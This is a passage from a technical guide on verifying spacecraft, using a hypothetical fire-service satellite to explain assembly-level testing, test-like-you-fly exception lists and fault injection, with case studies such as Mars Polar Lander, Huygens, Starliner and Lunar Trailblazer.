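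In an older edition of its software engineering handbook, NASA acknowledged that adoption of its modelling standard had been slow and attributed this to the vast differences between engineering systems. A rule general enough to cover both parachutes and power supplies can't give specialists in either much detailed help. NASA's software rules at the time required managers to use validated and accredited models when qualifying flight software or equipment, but mentioned the modelling standard only in a note, as a source of information.

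The standard also has weaknesses where it does apply. Many of its requirements call only for a record of an activity, and NASA explains that this does not make the activity itself mandatory. A team could comply with the requirement on sensitivity analysis by recording that it did none. Verification and validation are mandatory, but technical reviews are not, so a project may end up scoring its own model without outside review.

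The wording of the levels can also change a score. In NASA's summary, data pedigree reaches level 2 when "some" data are formally traceable, but the full definition requires "most". If a supplier's records covered a third of the data, the data pedigree would score 2 under the summary and 1 under the full definition.

The fire service could deal with most of this in Plover's contract. The contract should name NASA-STD-7009B, say which models the standard covers, set the thresholds, and require an independent review of any model in a red cell. It should also require the supplier to do the sensitivity analysis.

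## Verifying from component to complete system

Plover's bending model uses measurements of metal samples, and the team checked its predictions by warming the finished satellite. The sample and the satellite are at different levels of assembly, the stages of the build at which checks are made. Some faults are visible only when a part is checked alone, and others don't exist until the parts are connected.

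### The levels, and the order in which they close

The ECSS handbook lists equipment, subsystem, element and overall system as the four usual levels. Projects may also use the term "segment" for everything in space or everything on the ground. The handbook counts the ground segment as an element.

| Level | On Plover | What the team can usually test | What it usually has to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
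| Equipment | One reaction wheel | Performance beyond flight conditions | Wear over the full mission |
| Subsystem | Wheels, star tracker and control software | Response of the software to real hardware | Motion without gravity or air |
| Element | The satellite | Mass, vibration, operation in a vacuum chamber | Pointing in orbit, time to re-entry |
| Segment | Ground station and its software | Loading and checking an imaging plan | Outages over a year |
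| Overall system | Satellite, ground station and mapping software | One request followed through to a finished map | How many fires the service will find in five years |

Planning starts at the top of this table, because requirements on the satellite determine those on the wheel, and checking starts at the bottom. ECSS requires qualification and acceptance to close at the lower level first, but this rule governs only the formal agreement, so Plover's team could test the satellite while a report on the wheel was still unsigned. The handbook also advises finishing the lower-level work first, which makes faults easier to fix. Fixing a noisy bearing on the supplier's bench means changing one wheel. Once the wheel is inside Plover, it also means removing panels, disconnecting cables and repeating tests on everything the technicians disturbed.

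ECSS allows projects to drop the subsystem level to save money. If Plover's supplier did this, the wheels and the control software would first run together in the finished satellite, when a mismatch between them would be most expensive to fix.

### What has to be checked low down

The only sure way to find out how much load a part can take is to load it until it breaks. Suppose a bracket on Plover fails at 9 kN, and shaking the whole satellite puts 2 kN through it. The team can't find the bracket's limit by shaking the satellite harder, because a solder joint somewhere else would probably break first. It has to test a spare bracket separately, pulling it until it breaks.

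Parts also get harder to inspect and measure as the build goes on. An inspector can see the joints on a circuit board until someone closes the lid, and an engineer can measure a voltage inside a unit until the connector carrying it is attached to another unit. NASA therefore calls for verification at the lowest component level when a requirement can't be checked at a higher one.

The mix of verification methods changes from component to complete system. Severe tests and close inspection are easiest on single units. At higher levels, tests tend to be gentler and more concerned with function, and analysis covers conditions that no chamber can provide for the whole satellite. Review of design also becomes more useful because there are more records from lower-level tests. ECSS sets no fixed proportions and permits all four methods at every level.

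### What appears only when parts are joined

Plover has 14 electronic units, which make 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 possible pairs. The units in most pairs will never affect each other, but somebody has to find the pairs that do. Boeckel, Timmins and Mercy, engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, included finding unexpected interactions between subassemblies, particularly under environmental stress, among the aims of a spacecraft test programme.

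Some of these interactions are mismatches at an interface, such as two connectors that fit together but carry different signals on the same pin. Others depend on timing. If the star tracker reports Plover's orientation 0.2 seconds late while the satellite is turning at 0.5 degrees per second, the report is wrong by 0.1 degrees, twice the limit in PLV-3. The tracker can still pass its own accuracy test, and the control software can still pass a test with simulated data that arrive on time.

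Shared power causes similar trouble. Suppose the transmitter needs 50 watts, the heaters 45 and the wheels 40 during a fast turn, and the power system can supply 120. Any two can run together, but all three need 135 watts, so the voltage drops and the computer may restart. Electromagnetic interference can occur without a shared wire, as when the transmitter's signal leaks into the camera's cable and puts stripes on the picture.

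Software is particularly exposed to these effects because it acts on whatever its sensors report. A simulated sensor behaves as its programmer expected the real one to. ECSS therefore prefers tests with the actual interfaces to tests with simulators, and recommends integrated end-to-end tests of complex chains of functions even when each function has passed its own tests.

### Following one command to the finished picture

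An end-to-end test runs a complete operational sequence, or thread, through all the systems that take part in it. In NASA's account, such a test covers the flight hardware, its control and communications, and the processing of its data. For Plover, one thread might be:

1. A fire officer requests a picture of a valley.
2. An operator turns the request into an imaging plan and sends it through the real ground software.
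3. Plover's receiver accepts the plan and its computer stores it.
4. At the planned time, the computer commands the wheels to turn the satellite and the camera to take a picture. A rig simulates the motion and puts a warm target in front of the camera.
5. Plover compresses the picture and transmits it.
6. The ground software unpacks the data and marks the fire on a map.
7. The officer opens the map, and the team compares the marked position with the one it gave the target.

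Suppose the ground software writes times in UTC, the ordinary civil standard, while Plover's clock keeps GPS time, which is 18 seconds ahead. Each system works correctly on its own, but together they take the picture 18 seconds early. The point beneath the satellite moves at about 7 km per second, so the camera photographs a place some 126 km away. The thread exposes the mistake if the rig has its own clock. If the rig takes its time from Plover, the simulated valley also arrives 18 seconds early and the test passes.

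NASA recommends running the final end-to-end test before launch on the flight articles in their flight configuration, if possible. Testers concentrate on the external interfaces between systems, including those with people, rather than the inner workings of each system. A successful run doesn't verify equipment that it didn't use. If Plover has two radios and two computers, there are four combinations to try, even without counting different operating modes. NASA therefore calls for scenarios for every mode and mission phase, including contingencies.

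### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from after it turned to enter the atmosphere. A board appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the probable cause was software that registered a jolt from the lander's legs as touchdown.

Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the surface. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from one leg was enough to stop them. According to JPL's reconstruction, the descent would have gone like this:

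1. The software started reading the sensors 100 times a second, well before the landing.
2. At about 1,500 m, with the lander still on its parachute, the legs swung out. The movement made a sensor briefly signal a touchdown. After two consecutive readings, the software recorded that the leg had landed.
3. The false signal died away, but the software kept the record.
4. About a minute later, at 40 m, the radar readings allowed the software to use the touchdown data. It first checked for broken sensors by looking for any that were still signalling contact. None were, so it treated all three as healthy.
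5. The software now had a recorded touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act, so it shut down the engines.

The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. Falling the last 40 m under Martian gravity of about 3.7 m/s² would have brought it to

$$\sqrt{13^2 + 2 \times 3.7 \times 40} \approx 22 \text{ metres per second},$$

or about 50 miles per hour. The software for the next lander, planned for 2001, included one more instruction, which cleared the old record before each new reading.

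The false signals were short, but so was the interval between readings. With a reading every 10 milliseconds, a signal lasting less than 10 milliseconds could never produce two in a row, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. For a duration *d* in between, if the signal can start at any moment in the cycle, the chance is (*d* − 10)/10. Engineers deployed the 2001 lander's legs twice in a cold vacuum chamber and measured these signals:

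| Leg position | First test | Chance of a recorded touchdown | Second test | Chance of a recorded touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 12 ms | 20% | 16 ms | 60% |
| 120° | 26.5 ms | 100% | 12 ms | 20% |
| 240° | 7.3 ms | 0% | 25 ms | 100% |

Either deployment would have stopped the engines early. Having three legs made this more likely. Even if each leg had given only a 12-millisecond signal, the chance that at least one would register was 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, if the legs behaved independently.

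### How the warning got lost

One sentence in the system-level requirements should have prevented this. It specified that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height the project later changed to 40 m. It was the last of three sentences in a single numbered requirement. The other two set the sampling rate and required the software to start sampling early, to keep the processor load constant. The software specification included those two but omitted the third.

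Limiting each requirement to one statement might have helped, since a separately numbered requirement with no matching software requirement is easier to notice than a missing sentence. But even the complete text would have been a weak warning, because it didn't mention false signals from the legs. A programmer could have read it as an instruction about when to act on the data and still kept the old record.

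Other people knew about the signals. A leg test had shown them on 16 June 1997, two weeks before the team reviewed the touchdown code line by line. The engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend that review. The programmers tested the software against their specification, which was missing the relevant sentence. They also tested it with a sensor stuck permanently on, which it correctly ignored. That gave the team some confidence, but a stuck sensor is a different fault from one that signals briefly and recovers.

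On 4 June 1998, the team deployed the legs of the assembled spacecraft with the flight software's touchdown code running. The test combined the real legs, sensors and software, but the sensors gave no signal, even when technicians pushed up on the footpads. The technicians had followed a wiring drawing that contained an error. They rewired the sensors and pushed on the footpads again, and the software detected a touchdown, but they didn't repeat the leg deployment.

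Pushing on a footpad showed that the new wiring worked, but only another deployment would have shown how the software handled a moving leg, which the original test was meant to check. JPL's board concluded that a rerun might have exposed the fault, and recommended repeating any test whenever the hardware or software involved in it changes.

After the loss of another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, JPL had assembled more than 50 experts to look for ways the landing might fail, and they listed a premature touchdown signal as one. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, described the software and its testing, and the experts were satisfied. The fault was finally found when a test engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway.

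### A probable cause

The lander did not transmit during its descent, so there are no flight data to confirm this account. JPL's board considered the evidence compelling but could not rule out other causes. It rated seven failure modes as plausible, including loss of control, a heat shield damaged by a micrometeoroid, and a landing site too rough to survive. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, a separate inquiry, also called the false signals the most probable cause. Thomas Young, who led it, said the sensors had tripped in four of five leg deployments on the 2001 lander, Spaceflight Now reported. These tests are good evidence that the fault would have destroyed the lost lander if it was still working when it reached 40 m, but they can't show that it was.

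The same spacecraft carried two small probes, called Deep Space 2, that were meant to hit the ground at about 200 metres per second and bury themselves in it. Both were also lost. JPL's board noted that engineers had run more than 50 impact tests on parts and partial assemblies, but none on a complete, powered probe. Management had cancelled the powered test, and no suitable air gun existed for firing the probe inside its protective shell. The flight batteries arrived too late for impact tests, so the project relied on tests of eight cells from an earlier batch. One was damaged, but none failed completely. Even if the true rate of complete failure were 31%, all eight cells would avoid it one time in twenty.

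The probes' design also prevented functional testing once a probe was inside its shell. The board did not identify a single most probable cause for the probes' loss.

### Counting what each check caught

JPL's board also listed 45 functions that a prudent project would have verified at system level for the Mars Polar Lander, and judged how well the project had verified each one. Sorted by method, its ratings were:

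| Method | Functions | Adequate | Inadequate | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 28 | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| Analysis | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Similarity | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 45 | 30 | 14 | 1 |

Analysis looks much worse than testing here, but the project probably used it for the functions that were hardest to test, and the board made its ratings after the loss. The location of the gaps is more informative. Five of the seven functions in the final powered descent had inadequate verification. Those five involved shifting propellant, propellant temperatures, control stability, radar returns from the terrain, and engine exhaust hitting the ground. Most were interactions between parts of the lander or between the lander and its surroundings. The thrusters themselves had passed adequate tests.

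To compare levels of testing across many spacecraft, analysts need to know how many defects each level missed. One common measure of a test's effectiveness is

$$E = \frac{\text{failures the test found}}{\text{failures available to find, including those in early flight}}.$$

Suppose that, across several satellites like Plover, equipment tests find 30 defects, subsystem tests 10 and satellite tests 8, and that 2 more appear soon after launch. If all 50 were present and detectable from the start, the effectiveness of the three levels is 30/50, 10/20 and 8/10, or 60%, 50% and 80%. The satellite tests found the fewest defects but were the most effective, because only 10 were left to find.

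A high count at satellite level can therefore mean that the satellite tests were good or that the equipment tests were poor. Weigel's MIT thesis, *Spacecraft System-Level Integration and Test Discrepancies* (2000), examined the distribution and cost of problems found at the system level. Working out how many defects the suppliers missed would also require matching records from the suppliers. The formula also assumes that every defect can be detected at every level, but no test of the sensor alone could have found Mars Polar Lander's software fault.

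The evidence favours testing the complete spacecraft. *The Effectiveness of Satellite Environmental Acceptance Tests* (published online in 2006) concluded that system-level environmental testing reduces early flight failures appreciably. It is less clear how often to repeat such tests after a repair. Aerospace Corporation (2017) studied satellites that were retested in thermal vacuum and found fewer than one defect per retest, significantly fewer than in the first test. It recommended basing retest decisions on technical risk, and testing units rigorously so that fewer of their defects reach the satellite.

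That study covered only satellites that had been retested, so it can't show how those that skipped the retest fared in orbit. Its average of less than one defect per retest also doesn't show how serious each defect was. If the Mars Polar Lander team had repeated the leg deployment test, they might have found only one fault, but that fault probably caused the loss of the lander.

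## Testing as the mission will be flown, and recording the exceptions

The touchdown sensors were miswired during the first leg deployment test on the assembled Mars Polar Lander, and this was the difference from flight that mattered. Every ground test differs from flight in some way, but most of the differences are harmless. "Test like you fly" means finding these differences before launch and deciding what to do about each one.

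Engineers used the phrase "test like you fly" loosely until a string of mission failures led the Aerospace Corporation to turn it into a procedure. *Test Like You Fly* (White, Tilney and colleagues, 2010) set out the process, and *Test Like You Fly Process Guide for Space, Launch, and Ground Systems* (White and Tilney, 2016) revised and extended it. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center has a similar rule called "test as you fly".

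A test written for a requirement might check whether Plover can hold its camera within 0.05 degrees, while a like-you-fly test checks whether Plover and its operators can get through a working day. White and Tilney point out that some missions met all their requirements on the ground and still failed soon after launch. Engineers usually vary one condition at a time to see its effect, but in flight many conditions change together and in a particular order. In the worst case White and Tilney mention, a programme ran its function tests in alphabetical order.

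### From slogan to procedure

White and Tilney's process has seven steps and covers the whole design of a test programme. The part that deals with differences comes down to this:

1. List the mission's characteristics. The team writes out the timeline and notes the equipment, software version, environment, timing, starting conditions and people involved in each event. Events that happen for the first time, or that could end the mission, matter most.
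2. Compare each planned test with the list. White (2008), in *"Test Like You Fly" Philosophy Applied to Ground Segment Testing*, used a grid with a row for each event and a column for each characteristic, marked "can", "should" or "can't". For the moment when a satellite first finds the Sun, the environment is a "can't" and the remaining columns are "can".
3. Record the differences, which are called exceptions. They include anything the test adds, such as ground power or a simulator.
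4. Judge what fault each difference could hide, and the worst that fault could do.
5. Look for that fault by another means, or have someone with the authority to do so accept the risk.

White and Tilney advise recording only the exceptions that could credibly hide a mission-ending fault. This keeps the list short, but whoever filters the exceptions has to imagine the fault first, which can be very hard.

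NASA's WIRE infrared telescope, launched in 1999, had a fault that ground tests missed. When the box that fired its explosive devices was switched on in orbit, a chip inside gave a stray signal. The signal blew off the telescope's cover, and the frozen hydrogen that cooled the telescope escaped, ending the mission. The signal came within 14 milliseconds of power-on, and only if the chip had been without power for some hours. Engineers had switched the box on many times on the ground but had never left it off for long enough. Their bench power supply also raised the voltage too slowly for the stray signal to close the relays. In the system test, a simulator stood in for the explosives, and its designers had delayed its response by 23 milliseconds to protect the relay contacts.

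These were all reasonable conveniences, and none would have looked dangerous to an engineer who didn't know about the chip. But that engineer could still have written "simulator ignores the first 23 milliseconds", and a colleague might then have asked what happens in those milliseconds. It seems better to record every difference in one line and save the longer analysis for the worrying ones.

White and Tilney also warn against dismissing a fault because it seems unlikely, since the faults that ended past missions had seemed unlikely too. This is good advice, but they are wrong to argue that a flaw's probability should be 50% because it either exists or doesn't. Two possibilities needn't be equally likely. If Plover had 20 exceptions and each had an independent 50% chance of hiding a critical flaw, the chance that there were none would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million, which is too low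 to justify a launch. A team can rank exceptions by their worst outcome without assigning them all the same made-up probability.

### Four entries for Plover

Four entries in Plover's exceptions list might look like this:

| Difference from flight | Reason | Fault it could hide | Worst outcome | Other cover | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rig carries the solar array's weight as it unfolds | Physics | A weak hinge that the rig helps along | No power; mission lost | Measure the hinge's force in the cold and compare it with the resistance | Fire service accepts the remaining risk |
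| A lamp stands in for the Sun, and Plover can't turn freely | Physics | A reversed sign that turns the array away from the Sun | Flat battery; mission lost | Move the lamp to each side in turn while an observer checks which way each wheel spins | Covered, once the observer has signed the report |
| A ground supply provides up to 500 watts; Plover's own system provides 120 | Convenience | A voltage drop when the transmitter, heaters and wheels run together | Computer restarts during fast turns | Repeat the test on Plover's battery | Exception removed |
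| The longest continuous run is 72 hours; the mission is five years | Cost | Faults that build up slowly, such as a counter reaching its limit | Repeated restarts, lost pictures | Run the flight software for 60 days on a spare computer | Fire service accepts the risk beyond 60 days |

The length of the run in the last entry matters because a computer that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number runs out of numbers after 2^32 milliseconds, or 49.7 days. A 60-day run would catch this fault, but a 30-day run would miss it.

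The entry about the lamp shows that some faults can still be tested for when the reason given for an exception is "physics". No laboratory can let Plover turn freely in sunlight, but finding a reversed sign doesn't require free motion. A technician with a lamp and a good view of the wheels can do it in an afternoon.

### Differences forced by physics and differences chosen

Ordinary environmental tests have many exceptions to flight conditions, according to White and Tilney. A typical acoustic test lasts 60 seconds, while a rocket's ascent can take up to an hour. A vacuum chamber may need eight hours to reach the low pressure that a satellite experiences within minutes of launch. A thermal test typically has four to eight hot and cold cycles, but a satellite may go through thousands in orbit.

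Some of these differences come from the equipment and some from the budget. If more time or money would remove a difference, the project has chosen that exception, and the entry should state how much time and money removing it would take. People have an incentive to describe chosen exceptions as forced, because they don't have to defend forced ones. A reviewer can question an estimate such as "two weeks and $80,000" but not an entry that just says "impossible".

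The answer can also change during a project. Until technicians fold the solar array for launch, engineers can choose whether to test it with the final software. After that, the test is close to impossible. That's one reason to compare the tests with the mission more than once. Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, NASA engineers on the Artemis Moon programme, describe the process as a continual assessment.

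### Who approves an exception

An older version of Goddard's rule, shown in NASA's *GOLD Rules Webinar*, said missions "shall" test as they fly. Projects had to document and explain each deviation and submit a waiver. The rule's previous edition (NASA Goddard, 2023) still used waivers, each covering only the elements it named.

The current edition, NASA Goddard's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025), says "should". The project takes its deviations to a peer review instead of seeking waivers, and representatives of each engineering division discuss them all in one sitting. Goddard made this change because handling deviations one by one took too long. Accepting one deviation doesn't cover others found later, and missions with a higher tolerance for risk may use a less formal review.

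Reviewing the exceptions together also has a technical advantage, because several can hide the same fault, as they did on WIRE. A waiver records who made each decision, but a meeting may not, so a project that reviews exceptions together should also record who accepted each one.

The Aerospace Corporation's assurance checks also cover exceptions. *Integration & Verification Planning* asks reviewers to identify each deviation and its justification or waiver. *Design Assurance* asks for a clear method of rating how critical the exceptions are and a record of the evidence that cleared the critical ones. If a team can't clear a suspected fault with its own resources, White and Tilney want it to go to the programme's managers, who can find more money or accept the risk knowingly.

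### Huygens: a receiver tested without the speed

Huygens was an ESA probe that NASA's Cassini spacecraft carried to Saturn after a launch in 1997. It was to descend through the atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon, and send its data by radio to Cassini, which would relay them to Earth. Cassini would be approaching the probe at about 5.6 km per second. Motion at that speed raises every frequency in a signal by the same fraction, which is the Doppler effect:

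$$\frac{5.6}{300{,}000} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-5}$$

The probe's radio wave had a frequency of about 2 billion cycles per second, so it shifted by about 37,000 cycles per second. The data stream of 8,192 bits per second sped up by only about 0.15 bits per second. The receiver had to follow both changes, even though the second looks negligible.

Engineers at Alenia Spazio, the Italian company that built the link, allowed for the Doppler shift in the radio wave. According to The Space Review, they also understood early in the design that the Doppler effect would shift the data signal. But the receiver that flew couldn't follow the shifted data signal. In *Huygens communications package under investigation*, ESA estimated the extra loss at up to 10 decibels, which would leave as little as a tenth of the expected signal power.

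The exception was that nobody had tested the receiver before launch with the data signal shifted as it would be at Titan. ESA later set up an enquiry board, partly to find out why the problem had gone unnoticed, which suggests that nobody had been tracking the gap as a risk. In principle, the missing test only required feeding the receiver a complete signal with every frequency raised by 19 parts per million. NASA recorded the lesson in 2004 under the title *Test Telecommunications Links End-to-End, and Don't Forget the Doppler*.

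The test eventually took place in space. Boris Smeds, an ESA engineer, proposed imitating the probe's signal from a ground station, and found that almost all the necessary equipment was already there. He resubmitted his procedure six months later and got approval, according to ESA's *Modest hero sparks team response*. ESA's *Huygens fifth checkout detailed report* describes the test, which ran in February 2000 from NASA's station at Goldstone, California, and was designed as a complete check of the receivers. The receiver lost data when the signal included the Doppler shift, but otherwise worked well.

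The enquiry board presented its findings that December, SpaceNews reported. Uncorrected, the fault could have led to the loss of 80% to 90% of the data. Engineers changed Cassini's path so that it would approach the probe more slowly, and Huygens landed successfully in January 2005. The mission could recover because its seven-year cruise left time to find the fault, and most missions have no cruise nearly that long.

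### Starliner: a test that stopped too soon

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first flight, without a crew, in December 2019. After separating from its Atlas V rocket, it was supposed to fire its engines to reach orbit and continue to the International Space Station. But its mission timer was off by about 11 hours because the capsule had read the time from the rocket too early, before the final countdown. Starliner missed its engine firing and used much of its propellant holding its orientation. Controllers got it into orbit, but it could no longer reach the station, and it landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

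Boeing had tested the flight software in segments. Its joint test with the rocket's manufacturer ended when the capsule separated, so nobody saw what the wrong time would do next. Running the whole flight from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, but another quarter of an hour of simulated flight would have been enough to catch this fault. The capsule separated about 15 minutes after launch, and the engine firing was due at about 31 minutes. Boeing's programme manager said afterwards that continuing the joint test as far as the engine firing would have revealed the problem.

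While Starliner was in orbit, engineers looked for other mistakes and found incorrect thruster commands for discarding the service module, the section behind the capsule. The module could have hit the capsule just before re-entry. Boeing had qualified the software with an emulator in place of the module's real controller, which was in use for engine tests. The team sent up a correction a few hours before landing.

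Both exceptions were choices, since the hardware and time to avoid them were available. It isn't publicly known whether anyone recorded them, because NASA released only a summary of the joint review's recommendations and described the full list as proprietary. The published recommendations included a complete test run before each flight with as much flight hardware as possible, and work on the gaps in simulators and emulators.

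### Intuitive Machines: a risk that the company accepted

In February 2024, a lander called Odysseus, built by the Texas company Intuitive Machines, became the first private spacecraft to land softly on the Moon. It was meant to measure its height with laser rangefinders. The lasers could damage people's eyes, so they had a safety switch that someone had to set by hand before launch, and nobody did. The team discovered this in lunar orbit, only hours before the landing.

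Engineers wrote a software patch so that the Odysseus lander could use an experimental NASA laser instrument on board. The patch lacked a flag to mark the instrument's readings as valid, so the lander ignored them. Without a direct measurement of its height, Odysseus landed faster than planned, broke a leg and tipped over. It still sent back data for about a week.

The exception was that the team had never fired the rangefinders on the assembled lander, and in this case the company knew it. Mike Hansen, its head of navigation, said afterwards that the test would have been very time-consuming and costly, and that the company had acknowledged and accepted the risk.

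The company identified the difference, and someone accepted the risk, but the company seems not to have looked for another way to catch the fault. Firing the lasers at a target would have revealed the problem with the switch. An electrical check of the laser's enabling circuit or a line on the pre-launch checklist probably would have too. "We have not fired the laser" is a vague description of the risk. Asking which faults a firing would reveal might have produced a short list, with "laser still disabled" near the top.

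### Lunar Trailblazer: an exception that nobody recorded

Lunar Trailblazer was a small NASA orbiter designed to map water on the Moon. It launched on 26 February 2025 as an extra passenger with Intuitive Machines' second lander, and controllers lost contact the next day. The mission cost $72 million, according to NPR (2026), which obtained the review board's report through a freedom-of-information request. The spacecraft's software had pointed its solar panels 180 degrees away from the Sun.

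NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) explains why the ground tests missed the error. Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, tested the motors that turn the panels. A positive command turned each motor clockwise, as the interface document specified. Somebody flagged that the two panels turned in opposite directions, and the team closed the flag with a note that the flight software would account for it. But the software's authors had defined each motor's axis as pointing out of the spacecraft instead of into it, so they expected a positive command to turn the motor anticlockwise. The motor test couldn't reveal the mismatch because it didn't use the final flight software.

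A proper test of the panels' direction, called a phasing test, was on the project's "incompressible test list", the tests a project commits not to drop. Lockheed Martin's test without the final software and operating procedures was therefore an exception, but the team didn't notice this, and it never reached a risk list. Shortly before shipping, the team loaded a new safe-mode configuration and ran a shortened test, but by then the panels couldn't move.

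Giving the assembled spacecraft its flight commands and watching which way the panels faced should have caught the error. Goddard's rules describe this kind of check, though JPL, which managed the project, has separate rules. Goddard's recommend testing automatic control systems from input to output, with an independent observer because signs are easy to confuse. They also recommend providing a way to reverse the sign by command after launch.

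Whether the test would have saved the mission is less certain. The board blamed the combination of the panel error and many wrong responses by the onboard fault protection, and judged that the team could have recovered from any single problem given enough time. Another problem was that a radio came back from a reset in the wrong configuration. For about four hours, controllers could see its signal but couldn't send the commands they had prepared to turn the panels to the Sun.

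### What the tests cost, and what they find

The usual objection to like-you-fly testing is that it costs too much. It occupies the satellite, the ground station and the operators at the same time, usually in the last months before launch, when every delay is expensive. White and Tilney cite ESA guidance that calls for two end-to-end tests, six months and three months before launch, each lasting one to two weeks. If Plover's team of 20 costs $5,000 per person per week, four weeks of testing costs $400,000 in staff time alone. On a fixed budget, that money comes out of something else, perhaps another test.

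White and Tilney base their reply on 50 end-to-end tests of 23 spacecraft. Each test found an average of 3.6 problems serious enough to cut short the primary mission, even though the teams had already finished verifying their requirements. The average ranged from 2.6 per test on 20 spacecraft in ESA's programme to 9 on New Horizons, NASA's probe to Pluto. Deciding which problems are serious takes judgement, and operators might have fixed some of them in flight. But even if only one in ten would have ended a mission, that is about one mission saved for every three tests.

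Long test runs can be worth the money because some faults take time to appear. In one US Air Force programme, a 72-hour payload demonstration failed in the 68th hour because of software defects that all earlier tests had missed.

But the extra run needn't be very long. STEP Mission 1, a low-cost American military satellite, went through many simulated orbits in a vacuum chamber, and each time the engineers reset the clock after 102 minutes. The managers then paid for one continuous 12-hour run. About 20 minutes after the satellite's second simulated pass through the lowest point of its orbit, data from the secondary instruments began to overwrite data from the main one. The team could not have corrected the fault in orbit.

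Fairly cheap tests could also have caught the faults on Huygens, Starliner, Odysseus and Lunar Trailblazer. But nobody knows before launch which tests will matter, so the benefit of testing should be compared with the cost of running all of them. Suppose a project like Lunar Trailblazer had 40 such tests at $50,000 each, or $2 million in total. For a $72 million mission, they would pay for themselves if together they reduced the chance of losing it by 2.8 percentage points. That seems achievable, given the faults these four missions missed.

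Lunar Trailblazer's team was short of money and time for most of the project, but Lockheed Martin finished assembly and testing with reserves left. It then paused work for about six weeks before launch to reduce its charges. NASA's board found that nobody had asked to use the reserves.

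## Verifying fault protection by injecting faults

Lunar Trailblazer was lost partly because of wrong responses by its fault protection, the hardware and software that detect and respond to a spacecraft's faults. Plover needs fault protection because it will be out of contact with the ground for most of each day. Under the main requirement, PLV-6, the satellite must turn its solar array to the Sun within 30 minutes of losing track of its orientation, without a command from the ground.

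A healthy satellite never has to do this, so the team would learn nothing about PLV-6 from an ordinary test. The team has to cause the fault on purpose and watch what happens. Engineers call this fault injection.

### What fault protection does

NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft that the agency had not yet approved, covers these functions:

- Detection: software compares a reading with a limit and rules out stray readings before it raises an alarm.
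- Isolation: it works out which unit contains the fault. Sometimes it can skip this, because restarting everything cures the problem whatever the cause.
- Decision: it chooses a response, usually from a table that engineers wrote before launch.
- Response: it switches to a spare unit, restarts something, or gives up the current work and enters safe mode. In safe mode a spacecraft keeps its array on the Sun and its radio link open, and waits for instructions.

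Waiting for several bad readings in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Suppose electrical noise corrupts one reading in 1,000, and Plover's software reads a sensor once a second. An alarm triggered by any single bad reading would go off about 86 times a day. If the software waits for three bad readings in a row, and the errors are independent, the chance of even one false alarm in five years is about 15%, but each real alarm comes two seconds later. Errors often aren't independent, though, as with the false touchdown signals from Mars Polar Lander's legs.

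The response also has to finish before the failure does permanent harm. To check this, engineers add up the delays in the sensor, the data link, the filter, the software and the response, and compare the total with the time available. A small fault can be more dangerous than a large one. A big propellant leak sets off an alarm within seconds, but a slow one can stay below the alarm's limit and lose more propellant in the end.

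### Why it is hard to verify

A spacecraft can fail in far more ways than it can work, yet projects usually give fault protection a small share of the verification budget. Many projects then need a jump in staff and time during system testing, which NASA calls "the bump".

The usual way of closing a requirement also works poorly for fault protection. If the requirement is that the system shall perform a certain response, an engineer picks one set of conditions, shows that the response happens, and closes the requirement. NASA contrasts this with trying to find conditions in which the requirement is not met, which is much harder.

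Fault protection can also cause a loss, because it can switch off working equipment. A false alarm during an engine firing could end an otherwise healthy mission. The tests therefore need to include fault-free cases, such as a noisy but healthy sensor or an unusually cold morning, in which the correct response is to do nothing.

### Injecting one fault

For PLV-6, the work might go like this:

1. Derive the case. A failure modes analysis goes through the parts and works out what happens if each one fails. A fault tree starts from a loss and works down to its causes. At the top of Plover's tree is "battery goes flat", and one branch below it is "array not facing the Sun". Under that branch, the tree might show that Plover gets into trouble only if the star tracker and the sun sensors both fail, so the pair is worth injecting.
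2. Choose the test bed (the table below compares three).
3. Write down the expected response and its time limit before the run. NASA recommends that the pass criteria include the expected condition of everything critical to the mission. Otherwise a run could pass because the array reached the Sun, even though the radio had switched off on the way.
4. Inject the fault. Engineers can overwrite a reading in the computer's memory, corrupt the data on a cable, or cut a unit's power.
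5. Compare the response and its timing with what the team wrote down.
6. Change the satellite's state and run the case again.

| Test bed | What it contains | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Flight software with simulated hardware | Thousands of quick runs | Simulated units may fail more neatly than real ones |
| Hardware in the loop | Real computer and some real units, connected to simulated surroundings | Timing, and reactions of real units | Slow, and often short of power and thermal hardware |
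| Flight vehicle | Plover itself | Real wiring and settings | Only harmless faults are allowed |

On the flight vehicle, engineers can lower an alarm's limit until a healthy reading sets it off. This tests the response to the alarm but not the detection of a real fault, since a failing sensor may produce readings very different from a healthy one's.

Suppose the hardware test bed gives these times after the team blinds the star tracker:

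| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Three bad readings, 10 seconds apart | 0.5 |
| Restart the star tracker and wait for a valid reading | 5 |
| Give up on it and find the Sun with the sun sensors | 10 |
| Turn the array to the Sun | 8 |
| Total | 23.5 |

Plover passes with 6.5 minutes to spare. The team then repeats the case with one reaction wheel switched off, so the turn takes 16 minutes instead of 8. The total is 31.5 minutes and Plover fails, though it would still survive. If the battery holds 100 watt-hours and the satellite draws 60 watts, a 36-minute pass through the Earth's shadow leaves 64 watt-hours, enough for another 64 minutes. PLV-6 doesn't specify whether the 30-minute limit applies when a wheel has already failed, and the supplier and the fire service should settle that before the test.

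### How the cases multiply

Suppose Plover's analysis lists 100 single faults. The number of ways to choose two or three of them is

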